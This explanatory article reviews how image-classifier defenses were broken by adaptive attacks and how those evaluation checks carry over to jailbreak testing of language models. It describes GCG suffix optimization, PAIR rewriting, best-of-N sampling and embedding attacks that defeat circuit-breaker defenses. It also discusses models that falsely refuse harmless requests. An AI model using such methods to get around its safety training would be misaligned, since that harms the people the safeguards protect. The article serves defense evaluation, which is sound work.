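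They then switched to the Brendel & Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves towards the original along the border between right and wrong labels. The attack reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it on the images still classified correctly reduced accuracy to 0%. This attack didn't exist when Pang's group first published, but PGD did, and PGD alone had already removed most of the claimed robustness. Three of the seven attacks in the original paper were also so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too.

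### An objective that gave the attack away

More steps wouldn't have helped against the detector that Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proposed in *The Odds are Odd*. It relies on the idea that a model's answer to an adversarial example is more sensitive to random noise than its answer to an ordinary image. Let z be the model's logits, y the label it predicts, i some other label and δ random noise. Apart from a rescaling step, the detector's score is

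E over δ [ z_i(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ) ] + [ z_y(x) − z_i(x) ]

The detector rejects the image if the score is above a threshold for any other label i. The left-hand term is large if noise often changes the model's answer. The right-hand term is the predicted label's lead on the image without noise, so it is large if the model is very confident. Together they give the lead on the image minus the average lead under noise. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the score works:

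| Image | Lead on the image | Average lead under noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Adversarial example from PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Adversarial example with the smallest possible change | 0.5 | −4 | 4.5 |
| Adversarial example that imitates an ordinary photograph | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The detector catches both standard attacks with a threshold of 3, for different reasons. PGD raises the model's confidence in the wrong label as far as it can, so the lead on the image is abnormally large. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the border between two labels, where a little noise changes the answer back.

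Roth and his co-authors tested an adaptive attack, which averaged PGD's gradient over the noise. This made the examples more stable under noise, but PGD still produced abnormally high confidence. They reported that their detector caught 71.4% of attacks at a budget of 8.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced the objective. They took an ordinary image of another class, recorded its logits, and used PGD to change the original image until its logits matched:

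minimize ‖ z(x′) − z(x_t) ‖²

x′ is the altered image and x_t is the ordinary image from the other class. The match gives x′ the same lead as an ordinary image, which keeps the right-hand term small. It also tends to keep the left-hand term small, because confidence and stability under noise are related. In a simple logistic regression model, confidence depends directly on the distance to the border between labels, and that distance determines how much noise can be added before the label changes. Deep networks don't follow this rule exactly, but the attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. It caught 10% when the attack used ten noise sources, which needed more computation. When the four also averaged the matching objective over the noise, the detector caught none, a lower rate than its false alarms on ordinary images.

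*Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) had independently presented a very similar attack. The four expected logit matching to fail against an adversarially trained model, whose logits are harder to control with small changes to the input, and they left that combination as an exercise for the reader.

### Gradients hidden on purpose

Most defenses that mask gradients do so by accident. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, did it deliberately, reasoning that white-box attacks need gradients. In each layer, their network keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and a layer produces 0.90, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.10. The network keeps 0.90 and 0.80. If a tiny change to the image raises the 0.79 to 0.81, that value replaces the 0.80, and the next layer suddenly receives a different input. The output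 therefore jumps at many points, and the gradient doesn't reflect these jumps.

With adversarial training, the network kept 50.7% accuracy under the strongest attack in one version of the paper and 50.0% in the version that the 2020 study cites. The same network with ordinary layers kept 43.6%. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng knew that masking can make black-box attacks stronger than white-box ones, and they checked for this. Their black-box attack, which used adversarial examples transferred from another network, left 73.4% accuracy, so the white-box attacks seemed stronger.

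This comparison reveals masking only if the black-box attack is strong. Networks trained from different starting points can differ greatly internally, even when they share an architecture, so adversarial examples often transfer poorly between them. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less. An attack that queries the defended model directly would have been a better test.

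The four first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They then plotted the loss close to a clean image. Even for changes of less than 0.1%, the loss was nearly flat, then jumped, then was flat again. The gradient described only the small flat area around the current point, so following it helped little.

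They needed the average slope over a wider area. They estimated it at each step from 20,000 random perturbations of the image and ran the attack for 100 steps, which took about two million perturbations per image. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the network without adversarial training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the network with it. Adversarial training worked much worse with the defense than it would have alone, because the attack used in training couldn't find the adversarial examples and so the network never learned to resist them.

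### A warning sign taken as good news

In an ordinary ten-class network, the correct outputs for any two labels differ in only two places. *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (Verma and Swami, 2019) uses an idea from data transmission to separate the labels further. In one version, each label has a 32-bit codeword that differs from every other codeword in 16 bits. Four networks each predict eight of the bits, and the system chooses the label whose codeword best matches the predictions. An attacker would have to change about half of the 16 differing bits to switch the answer from one label to another.

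This version kept 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, compared with 47.0% for the adversarially trained model from Madry's group. Verma and Swami also plotted accuracy against the budget, as the checklist advises. On MNIST, the defense still had nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every digit into the same grey square, so accuracy can't be above about 10%. The attack was therefore missing adversarial examples.

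Verma and Swami understood the point about grey squares and mentioned it in their paper, but they judged the curve by its direction instead of its height. Because accuracy fell quickly towards zero at larger budgets, they called the plot "crucial evidence that our approach has genuine robustness", and cited the 2019 checklist in the same sentence. The reviewers didn't stop the paper, and NeurIPS's published summary of the reviews (2019) called the results "very promising". So a team can run the right check and still draw the wrong conclusion if nobody compares the result with the value the check should give.

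Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code. Each network's output went through a function that squeezes it into a fixed range, then a logarithm, then a softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities), and the attack's loss took another logarithm. These steps would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors ruined the gradient. They removed the squeezing function and the logarithm from the version they attacked, and used a loss that copes better with extreme values. Accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, five times each from different starting points, and counted a success at any step rather than only at the last one. That brought accuracy below 5%.

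### Results that should have looked wrong

Two other papers contained similar warning signs. Temporal Dependency protects speech recognition and was the only one of the thirteen defenses that wasn't for images. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. If they differ too much, it rejects the recording as adversarial. Its designers tried three adaptive attacks, including one close to what the four researchers would have chosen. But that attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the distortion, so it had to contain an error.

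The designers hadn't released their attack code, so the four couldn't locate the error and rewrote the attack from its description. Their attack made the system transcribe the full recording as the attacker's chosen phrase and the first part as the beginning of that phrase. One version of the defense picks the cutting point at random, so they attacked three cutting points at once. The new attack always succeeded, and it needed a median distortion of 46 on a scale of 65,536 values, compared with 41 for a system with no defense.

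Mixup Inference blends each image with other images chosen at random and averages the model's answers. On an adversarially trained model, its designers reported 63.4% accuracy against attackers who didn't know about the blending and about 57% against attackers who did. This small difference made the four researchers suspicious. The Mixup Inference paper described the adaptive attack in two different ways, and the code showed that the designers had run several separate attacks on each image and averaged the resulting perturbations. If each attack fails, their average is unlikely to succeed.

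The four instead ran the blending inside the attack and averaged over the blended images at every step. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the model's 42.5% without the defense. They stopped there because the blending made each run take a lot of computation.

### Complicated attacks and missing ones

Complicated defenses led some designers to build complicated attacks. Turning a Weakness into a Strength rejects an image if random noise changes the model's prediction too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change its label. To get past both tests, its designers built an attack that combined four loss terms, without weights to balance all of them. The four researchers who broke the defense suspected that the term for fooling the classifier had outweighed the others. The designers' version of PGD also left out the sign function, which normally keeps every step the same size. As a result,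 their attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss and over 32% with another, though success rates with these two losses usually differ by only a few percentage points.

The replacement attack worked in two steps, without a combined loss. It first made an adversarial example with very high confidence, which passed the noise test but was too far from the border between labels to pass the other test. It then searched along the line back to the original image for a point that passed both. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the defense detected none of the adversarial examples.

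Asymmetrical Adversarial Training looked much stronger, and the four researchers attacking it thought at first that it would survive. It gives each class its own adversarially trained detector. Its designers had tested the detectors separately and written a loss for attacking the complete system. If an attack makes the classifier answer "cat", only the cat detector can reject the image, but the designers' loss raised the score of whichever wrong detector scored highest, which could be the truck detector. The four researchers targeted one wrong label at a time, so that the classifier and detector terms always had the same target. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11% in one version of the defense and from 55% to 37% in another.

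ME-Net removes random pixels and rebuilds the image before classifying it. Its designers had tried white-box, black-box and adaptive attacks, with many restarts, but hadn't averaged the gradient over different random choices. Averaging over 40 choices at each step reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%. When ME-Net was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, which is lower than the more than 40% that the same kind of network reaches with adversarial training alone.

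The generative classifier adds four terms to score each label, but only one of them mattered. The model's output also varied so much that it misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore send the same image repeatedly until the model made a mistake.

Two of the defenses were broken by attacks that their designers could easily have run. One of them, the Robust Sparse Fourier Transform, compresses an image to remove changes to a small number of pixels. Its designers claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 pixels changed, although earlier research had found that 25 changes can alter the label a person would give. They had tested it on adversarial examples made for the classifier without the compression step. When the four researchers included that step, an existing attack succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels, about the same as for an undefended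 model.

Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy trains a network to place each image near a fixed target point for its class. Its designers attacked it with a standard loss, which works badly when one logit is near 0 and the others are near −200. The four researchers who re-tested the defense instead changed each image so that the network placed it directly closer to another class's target point, and accuracy fell from 24% to below 0.5%.

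The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 (about 0.031) unless it says otherwise.

| Defense | Original claim or result | After the 2020 attack | Main flaw in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 13.1%; 50.0% with adversarial training | 0%; 0.16% | Used gradients that the defense had made useless |
| The Odds are Odd | 71.4% of attacks detected | None detected | Objective gave abnormal confidence |
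| Generative classifiers | Accuracy above 0% even at a budget of 25 | Attack succeeds 100% of the time; 90% on MNIST | Standard attacks on a complicated, variable score |
| Robust Sparse Fourier Transform | Over 75% on MNIST with 55 pixels changed | Median of 14.8 pixels needed | No adaptive attack |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | 24% | Below 0.5% | Loss didn't suit the new outputs |
| Error Correcting Codes | 57.4% | Below 5% | Rounding errors ruined the gradient |
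| Ensemble Diversity | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 | Too few steps, and steps too small |
| EMPIR | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 | No explicit adaptive attack |
| Temporal Dependency (speech) | Low success rate for an unlimited attack | 100% success; median distortion 46, against 41 undefended | Probably an error in the attack |
| Mixup Inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged failed perturbations |
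| ME-Net | 35%; 50% with adversarial training | 15%; 32% | Didn't average gradients over random choices |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | 30%; 55% in another version | 11%; 37% | Loss rewarded irrelevant detectors |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | PGD succeeds 8.5% or over 32% of the time at 0.1, depending on the loss | 0%, with no attacks detected | Four competing loss terms and an unusual PGD |

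### How far the results go

Designers from twelve of the thirteen papers confirmed that the attacks worked, and those of the other paper didn't reply, so there is little doubt about the breaks. Several defenses kept some accuracy, but the four researchers who attacked them weren't always trying to reduce it to zero. They wanted to know whether the original tests were good enough, and a large drop in accuracy shows that they weren't.

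The accuracy that remains after these attacks is still only an upper limit on a defense's true robustness. For Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, the four researchers gave reasons to think their result was close to the true figure: the design was simple, it showed no sign of gradient masking, and running the attack for 200 steps with ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

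The four also accept that other versions of the techniques behind these defenses may improve robustness, but they would want a strong adaptive evaluation before believing it. When they attacked ME-Net's classifier without the random pixel removal, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, even though it had no adversarial training. Training on damaged and rebuilt images therefore seems to help a little.

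All thirteen attacks assumed white-box access, so a defense might still help against someone who can only query the model. Mahmood, van Dijk and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defenses in that setting. Four of them were also among the thirteen: Ensemble Diversity, The Odds are Odd, Error Correcting Codes and k-Winners-Take-All. Their attacker labels training images by querying the defense, trains a substitute model on those labels, and then tries adversarial examples made for the substitute on the defense. Seven of the nine defenses, which must include at least two of the four, improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network. Since transfer attacks are often weak, even the larger gains may be overestimates.

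The attack on EMPIR shows that the themes aren't strict rules. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks, two of which store their numbers at low precision. An attacker needs to fool only two of the three, but the four attackers averaged the networks' probabilities and attacked the average. They knew that this loss was inconsistent and went against T4, but they tried it first because it was easy. It reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

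### Why the study says that attacks can't be automated

Tramèr and colleagues ask readers not to use their thirteen attacks as templates, because adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. Surviving a known attack, even one that was adaptive against an older defense, is therefore only a sanity check. They advise designers to focus on new attacks against their defense's weakest parts, and to move tests with non-adaptive attacks to an appendix.

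Their evidence comes from AutoAttack, the leading automated attack tool of 2020, which Croce and Hein had tested on four of the same defenses. It only partly succeeded against two of them, both of which the four researchers broke completely. It also couldn't be applied directly to many of the other defenses, such as those that detect and reject adversarial examples.

This is good evidence against relying on a fixed set of attacks, but weaker evidence that no automated tool will ever be able to evaluate defenses thoroughly. AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model, whereas the four researchers read each paper and its code, formed a hypothesis about the weak point, and changed the attack when an experiment failed. Their argument doesn't rule out a tool that could do the same, and later researchers tried to build one.

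## Which checks carry over to language models, and which must be rebuilt?

Many tests in the 2019 checklist assume that each input has one right label, that the attacker can make only small changes, and that the gradient is useful, which holds only for image classifiers. With a language model, an attack's success depends on whether someone judges the answer harmful, the attacker can usually write anything, and text doesn't change in small steps, so gradients are less useful. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that the field now studies less clearly defined problems. It also mentions the contrary view that jailbreaks may be the simpler problem, because the model only has to avoid one kind of behaviour, while a classifier has to get every label right.

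The table gives the nearest counterpart of the main items.

| Item for image classifiers | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|
| Assume the attacker knows the defense | The same |
| Stay within the stated threat model | The same, but say which parts of the conversation the attacker can write |
| Limit the size of the change | No single counterpart; report attempts, queries and computation |
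| Average over the defense's randomness | Sample many answers to each prompt |
| Run the attack until it stops improving | The same in principle, at a much higher cost |
| White-box attacks should beat black-box ones | Not a reliable test |
| An unlimited attack should always succeed | Attack the undefended model, or attack the model's internal version of the text |
| Report accuracy on clean inputs | Report usefulness and false refusals |

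### What the attacker knows and controls

The rule that the attacker knows how the defense works carries over unchanged, since it doesn't depend on the kind of input. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve language model defenses and distinguished three levels of access: white-box, black-box with the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and black-box with only the finished text. They assumed that the attacker has plenty of computing power at every level.

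Evaluations need to specify what the attacker can write in more detail for language models than for image classifiers. A chat service adds the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, to the user's message and marks where each speaker begins. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) specifies that the attacker can't remove the system prompt, alter those markers or write the opening of the model's answer. A defense that holds under these rules might still fail on a downloadable model, whose user can do all three.

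Attacks can break such rules by accident. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many attacks search directly over sequences of tokens, including some that no typed text can produce. For example, an attack may place the tokens "un" and "able" side by side, but typing "unable" may produce a single, different token. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a software toolbox that includes twelve attacks and checks the whole conversation for such sequences. In 3,000 attack runs, it rejected 2% more candidate prompts than earlier tools did, and the extra rejections affected 94% of the runs. A prompt that nobody can type doesn't break a defense that receives only text, just as an image outside the perturbation budget doesn't break an image defense.

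### Candidates for a budget

For images, the perturbation budget keeps the attacker from changing what the picture shows. A forbidden request needs no such limit, because it stays forbidden whatever text surrounds it. Evaluators still need some measure of effort, or they can't compare an attack that uses one attempt with one that uses ten thousand.

A token limit suits some prompt injections, where the attacker may control only one product review on a web page. It suits jailbreaks less well, because users can usually write long messages. The number of conversation turns matters too. Boreiko's group allowed one message and one answer, which leaves out attacks that lead the model towards a forbidden answer over several messages.

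Fluency is the closest relative of the pixel budget, because an evaluator can compute it from the text alone. Boreiko and colleagues counted how often each token follows another in a trillion tokens of ordinary text and code. From these counts they computed perplexity, which is high when the pairs in a text are rare:

perplexity = ( 1/P₂ × 1/P₃ × … × 1/P₈ )^(1/7)

P₂ is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on through a window of eight tokens. If each token had a 1 in 100 chance of following the one before, the perplexity would be 100. The attack budget is a perplexity limit of 38,276, which excludes gibberish but admits 99.9% of ordinary text. This limit stopped the strongest attack in its original form. A version adapted to the limit still succeeded 82% of the time on average over ten models, compared with 89% with no limit.

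Queries are easy to count, but one attack's query may take far more computation than another's. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of arithmetic. Processing a text of L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2 × N × L FLOPs. The paper plots the share of requests each attack has broken against the computation used so far. This corresponds to the checklist's plot of accuracy against perturbation budget.

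The plot can show differences between models that a single success rate doesn't. Ehghaghi's group tested an attack that rewrites requests with ready-made templates, using HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Within ten attempts, the attack succeeded on 99% of the requests against a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 94% against one with 7 billion. Reaching a 50% success rate took 2.8 times as much computation on the larger model. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters and so uses more computation per query, which may explain the whole difference. A model that takes more FLOPs to break therefore doesn't necessarily refuse more often.

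Researchers also disagree about what such costs mean. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that making attacks too expensive for realistic attackers could be as effective as making them fail. Nasr's group deliberately gave its attackers large budgets, and warns that a defense isn't secure in the way encryption is if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours. The 2018 advice against capping the attacker's computing time supports Nasr's group. A curve of attack success against budget avoids the problem if it extends to high budgets and the designers don't assume that no attacker can spend more than they did.

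*AdversariaLLM* records queries, elapsed time and FLOPs, and it separates the resources used to find a prompt from those used to sample answers to it. In some attacks, the search uses nearly all of the resources, while in others, which try thousands of simple variations, sampling does.

### Attempts and random answers

Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

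1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

For 100 attempts, 0.98^100 is about 0.13, so the attacker succeeds at least once with a probability of about 87%.

| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% | 98% |

One paper could correctly report a success rate of 2% for this defense and another 87%, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. A small test could also miss the weakness. An evaluator who tries each of 100 requests once has a 13% chance of seeing no successes.

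Real requests aren't equally easy to break, and 87% is the highest figure that an average of 2% allows. Suppose attempts never succeed on half of the requests and succeed 4% of the time on the other half. The average is still 2%, but 100 attempts on each request now break 98% of the vulnerable half, or 49% of all requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a method of prediction. They assume that the success chances of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that still resist then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α) as the number of attempts N grows. After measuring the success rate at n attempts, an evaluator can estimate it at a larger number:

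rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^α

If 100 attempts break 60% of requests and α is 0.4, then 1,000 attempts should break about 84%. If α is 0.1, they should break about 68%. In Feng's tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts from data on 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, while a simpler method's were off by 12.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the wording did worse than a more elaborate attack on the first attempt, but better by the fifteenth. A comparison based on one attempt would therefore have selected the wrong attack for someone who can try many times. Errors by the judge model also accumulate over repeated attempts. If it labels 1% of failed attempts as successes, there is a 63% chance that it will report at least one false success in 100 failed attempts.

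Repeated attempts work partly because a chat service normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Evaluators often use greedy decoding instead, which always takes the most probable token. This is useful for debugging an attack, as is fixing the random choices of an image defense, but many evaluations never restore the randomness.

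Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, ran five published attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. Most of these attacks normally end with a single greedy answer. When the researchers sampled many answers instead, the success rate rose by up to 37 percentage points for the same computation. Extra answers take little computation compared with the search for a prompt. In the best-known gradient attack, the one final answer uses less than 0.01% of the computation. Sampling could also change how the models ranked from safest to least safe.

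### The price of convergence

That gradient attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a short suffix to a forbidden request and improves the suffix step by step. At each step, it uses the gradient to list promising token swaps, tries a batch of them on the model, and keeps the best. It usually runs for 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to find one 20-token suffix for one request.

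The checklist's advice on restarts and doubling the steps therefore takes a lot of compute to follow. With 100 requests and ten restarts, GCG needs 256 million queries at the original step count, and the doubled run needs 512 million more. PGD needs far fewer queries for a CIFAR-10 image, and the model it attacks is much smaller. The convergence check still makes sense for text, but few academic groups have the compute to run it in full.

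*Risk Under Pressure* shows what happens without it. GCG ran for at most ten steps with 128 candidates each, or 0.5% of the usual total number of candidates. Even this took 3 to 10 GPU hours for 200 requests. The success rates measure how GCG performs with very little compute, and they can't show how well a model resists the attack.

More steps aren't always needed, though. In the position paper *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out that GCG can reach a substantial success rate in far fewer than the default 500 steps. Papers that run it at the default and report only the final success rate make it look less efficient than it is. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or the same success rate. *AdversariaLLM* tests the prompt after every step by default, which shows how fast an attack improves and where it could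 have stopped.

A plot of this kind can mislead, because every tested step is also another attempt. If an attack makes no progress and each of its prompts has the same 2% chance of success, the share of requests broken by at least one prompt still climbs to about 87% over 100 steps. This matters in practice, because the sampling study by Beyer and colleagues found that many common ways of optimizing a prompt had little effect on how harmful the answers were. An evaluator can plot two curves, one for the success rate of the current prompt and one for success at any step so far. If only the second rises, the attack is gaining from repetition and more optimization won't help.

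Another sanity check is weaker for the same reason. With images, if an attack's success rate falls as its budget grows, the attack is faulty. But when the budget is a number of attempts and any success counts, the rate can't fall, so even a faulty attack passes.

### When a white-box attack loses

For image classifiers, a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one is a sign of gradient masking. This check doesn't carry over to language models, because gradient attacks on text often do worse than black-box ones even when the model has no defense.

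Boreiko's group compared GCG with a gradient-free attack that puts the request into a hand-written template, adds a suffix, then tries random token swaps and keeps those that help. Over ten models, the gradient-free attack succeeded 89% of the time on average, compared with 28% for GCG. On Llama 3 8B, the figures were 95% and 9%. The gradient-free attack did better on all ten models, so an evaluator applying the 2019 rule would suspect gradient masking in every one, even though they were ordinary safety-trained models with nothing in their design to hide gradients. GCG had no template, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

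GCG is weak partly because tokens are discrete. A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, but the attacker has to replace a whole token, which may affect the model quite differently. The defense caused a similar problem in the k-Winners-Take-All network, but with text the problem comes from the input itself.

The objective is also a poor fit. GCG optimizes the prompt to make the model begin its answer with a set phrase of agreement, but the model can begin that way and then refuse, or comply in other words. This makes the loss inconsistent in the 2020 study's sense. Beyer and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a fully consistent loss for a model that produces free text, but they call for objectives closer to the attacker's real goal.

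*Risk Under Pressure* includes a case where the choice of attack reverses the conclusion about whether safety training helped. Ehghaghi's group tested Qwen3-4B and a version with extra safety training. The extra training reduced the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, from 98% to 75%. But the success rate of another attack, GCG, rose from 36% to 67%. The GCG result is hard to interpret because the runs were very short.

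Nasr's group calls gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommends attacks that work directly on text, including attacks by people, who still find weaknesses that automated search misses. GCG's failure against a defense is therefore little evidence that the defense works. Comparing GCG with black-box attacks could still be useful if the evaluator does it on both the undefended and the defended model. Suppose GCG succeeds 40% of the time on the undefended model and random search 80%. If the defense lowers GCG to 2% and leaves random search at 78%, it has mostly made gradients less useful. The evaluator needs the gap on the undefended model as a baseline, which image researchers could take for granted.

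The checklist's related warning against testing a defense only with the attack used to train it carries over without this difficulty. R2D2, a language model trained against GCG, resists other attacks that try to elicit the same kind of opening phrase, but according to Beyer's position paper, it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on such a phrase.

### Replacing the unlimited attack

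Attacks on language models usually have no limit on the input, and many still fail. An unlimited image attack can replace the input with a picture of something else. The closest equivalent for a language model is to paste harmful text into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. Rando's group mentions this as an attack that reveals no meaningful new weakness. It can show that the test software and the judge model work, but not that the attack can find a weakness.

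A better replacement is to run the same attack on the same model without the defense. The checklist recommends this only in its last tier, but for text it belongs near the top. An attack that succeeds on only 9% of requests against the undefended model can't reveal much about a defense, even if it succeeds on none with the defense in place.

This test would also catch many programming errors. Spaces around the markers in a conversation are easy to misplace, and in one experiment by Beyer and colleagues this mistake alone cut GCG's success rate by 28%. They also tried several reasonable set-ups for GCG on Llama 3.1 8B. With a system prompt, success varied from 71% to 85% depending on details such as the conversation format and numerical precision, and without one it was 47%. Boreiko's group, using a different system prompt, reported 10% for the same attack on a model of the same name. Part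 of the difference may be that Beyer's group counted a success at any step. A published success rate for GCG isn't a safe baseline for someone else's experiment, so evaluators have to measure their own.

The other replacement attacks the model's embeddings. A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. An attacker with white-box access can change these numbers directly, and the result doesn't have to match a real token. The input is then continuous, as in an image attack, so the gradient is useful again.

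Unlimited attacks on continuous inputs reach 100% success in other domains, and Schwinn and Geisler (2024) used this as a sanity check in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. Circuit breakers are a defense that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Its designers had reported that unlimited embedding attacks succeeded only 9.6% of the time on one model and 15.7% on another, which looked suspiciously low. Schwinn and Geisler changed the optimizer and the starting point, without tuning either, and success rose to 51.7% and 57.2%. When they also collected 20 answers per request during the attack instead of one, success rose to 100% on both models.

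The same attack also succeeded 100% of the time on three models without the defense. This result showed that the original test was faulty, but not how well circuit breakers resist typed prompts. Schwinn and Geisler call embedding attacks unrealistically strong for closed models, whose users can send only text.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unlimited embedding attacks essentially always succeed against all the methods it compares, so they can't rank defenses. An L2 limit like those used in image research wouldn't have helped, because the altered embeddings had almost the same length and direction as the originals. The paper instead limits how many numbers in each embedding the attacker can change. In the model Gemma 2 9B, each embedding has 3,584 numbers, and an attacker allowed 3.125% of them controls the same 112 in every token. Raising this share step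 by step gives a curve that should end near 100% attack success, as the checklist requires.

For scientific work on language models, Rando and colleagues similarly recommend choosing a narrow, exactly defined problem, as the pixel budget was, and measuring progress on it. The checklist's argument for the pixel budget is that a model that fails there will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks. That argument doesn't transfer to embeddings, because a model can fail against altered embeddings that no typed text could produce.

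### Usefulness and false refusals

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. For an image defense, evaluators can catch this kind of trick with one number, accuracy on clean inputs. A language model has no single task, so evaluators need to measure at least how well it still performs on ordinary work and how often it refuses harmless requests.

Beyer and colleagues found that many papers on defenses report only scores on general ability tests. These tests seldom contain prompts that sound dangerous, so a model can keep its score and still refuse many legitimate requests. Special test sets measure these mistaken refusals. XSTest has 250 safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to stab a balloon so that it pops. OR-Bench-Hard has 1,000 prompts written by a language model. Some test sets of this sort contain ambiguous cases. One prompt asks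 for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly so that the user can learn the warning signs, and a developer might reasonably want the model to refuse it.

Testing for false refusals takes only one answer per prompt, so the compute it needs is a poor reason to skip it. The results matter most when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a filter that wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests refuses about 100 of them for every attack it receives. Evaluators can't estimate that rate from XSTest alone, because its prompts are deliberately misleading and ordinary users send few like them. They also need a sample of normal traffic.

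Safety and false refusals have to be measured with the same set-up. *AdversariaLLM* describes a model that was trained with one system prompt. The model looks safe but overcautious with that prompt, and less safe but more helpful with another. A paper that measured safety with the first prompt and false refusals with the second would report a combination that no user could get.

### Noise

The standard CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. Jailbreak test sets usually have 100 to 500 requests, and Beyer's position paper lists studies that used only 40, 50 or 100. If an attack breaks 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%. A ten-point difference between two defenses tested on 150 requests each could be chance. The interval is also valid only if future requests resemble those in the test set, but real users may write in other languages or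 over several messages.

The paper also argues that small test sets make research affordable, and that 50 requests are enough when an attack succeeds on nearly all of them. This helps people who attack defenses more than people who build them. Fifty requests can show convincingly that a defense fails, but an attack that succeeds on none of them could still have a true success rate of about 5%, and better attacks or more attempts could raise that rate.

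Results from one model may not hold for another. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested a defense that paraphrases each request before the model sees it. With the defense, the attack success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral 7B. The paper calls these figures provisional. It also found that the ranking of its seven models depended on how it measured success.

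Even greedy decoding, which should always give the same answer to a prompt, sometimes doesn't. Evaluators run prompts in batches to save time, and batching can change the arithmetic enough to change the text. With a standard implementation, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to a prompt in a batch as it did to that prompt alone only 19% of the time, compared with 71% for the corrected version in the *AdversariaLLM* toolbox. The toolbox also saves every token sent to the model, because some conversation formats insert the current date, which changes the prompt from day to day.

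Releasing the model itself, one of the items on the checklist, is easy when the weights are open. But many influential language models run only on their developers' servers, and Rando's group notes that developers may change them without notice, sometimes in response to published attacks. If an attack stops working after a month, an outside researcher can't tell whether the original result was wrong or the developer changed the system.

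## Who restated the advice for language models, and what did they change?

Papers that were mainly about an attack, a set of defenses or a benchmark restated parts of the advice for language models, and two governments later did so in their guidance. Some researchers who had worked on image classifiers took part throughout, including Carlini and Tramèr, who helped write both the earliest and the fullest of these papers.

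### 2023: attack cost enters the threat model

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested the best text attacks of the time on cases where they knew an adversarial input existed, and the attacks failed to find it. The 2019 checklist recommends this kind of sanity check. They concluded that existing attacks were too weak to distinguish robust models from fragile ones, and they called for stronger attacks. GCG, the gradient attack that adds a suffix to a request, appeared about a month later.

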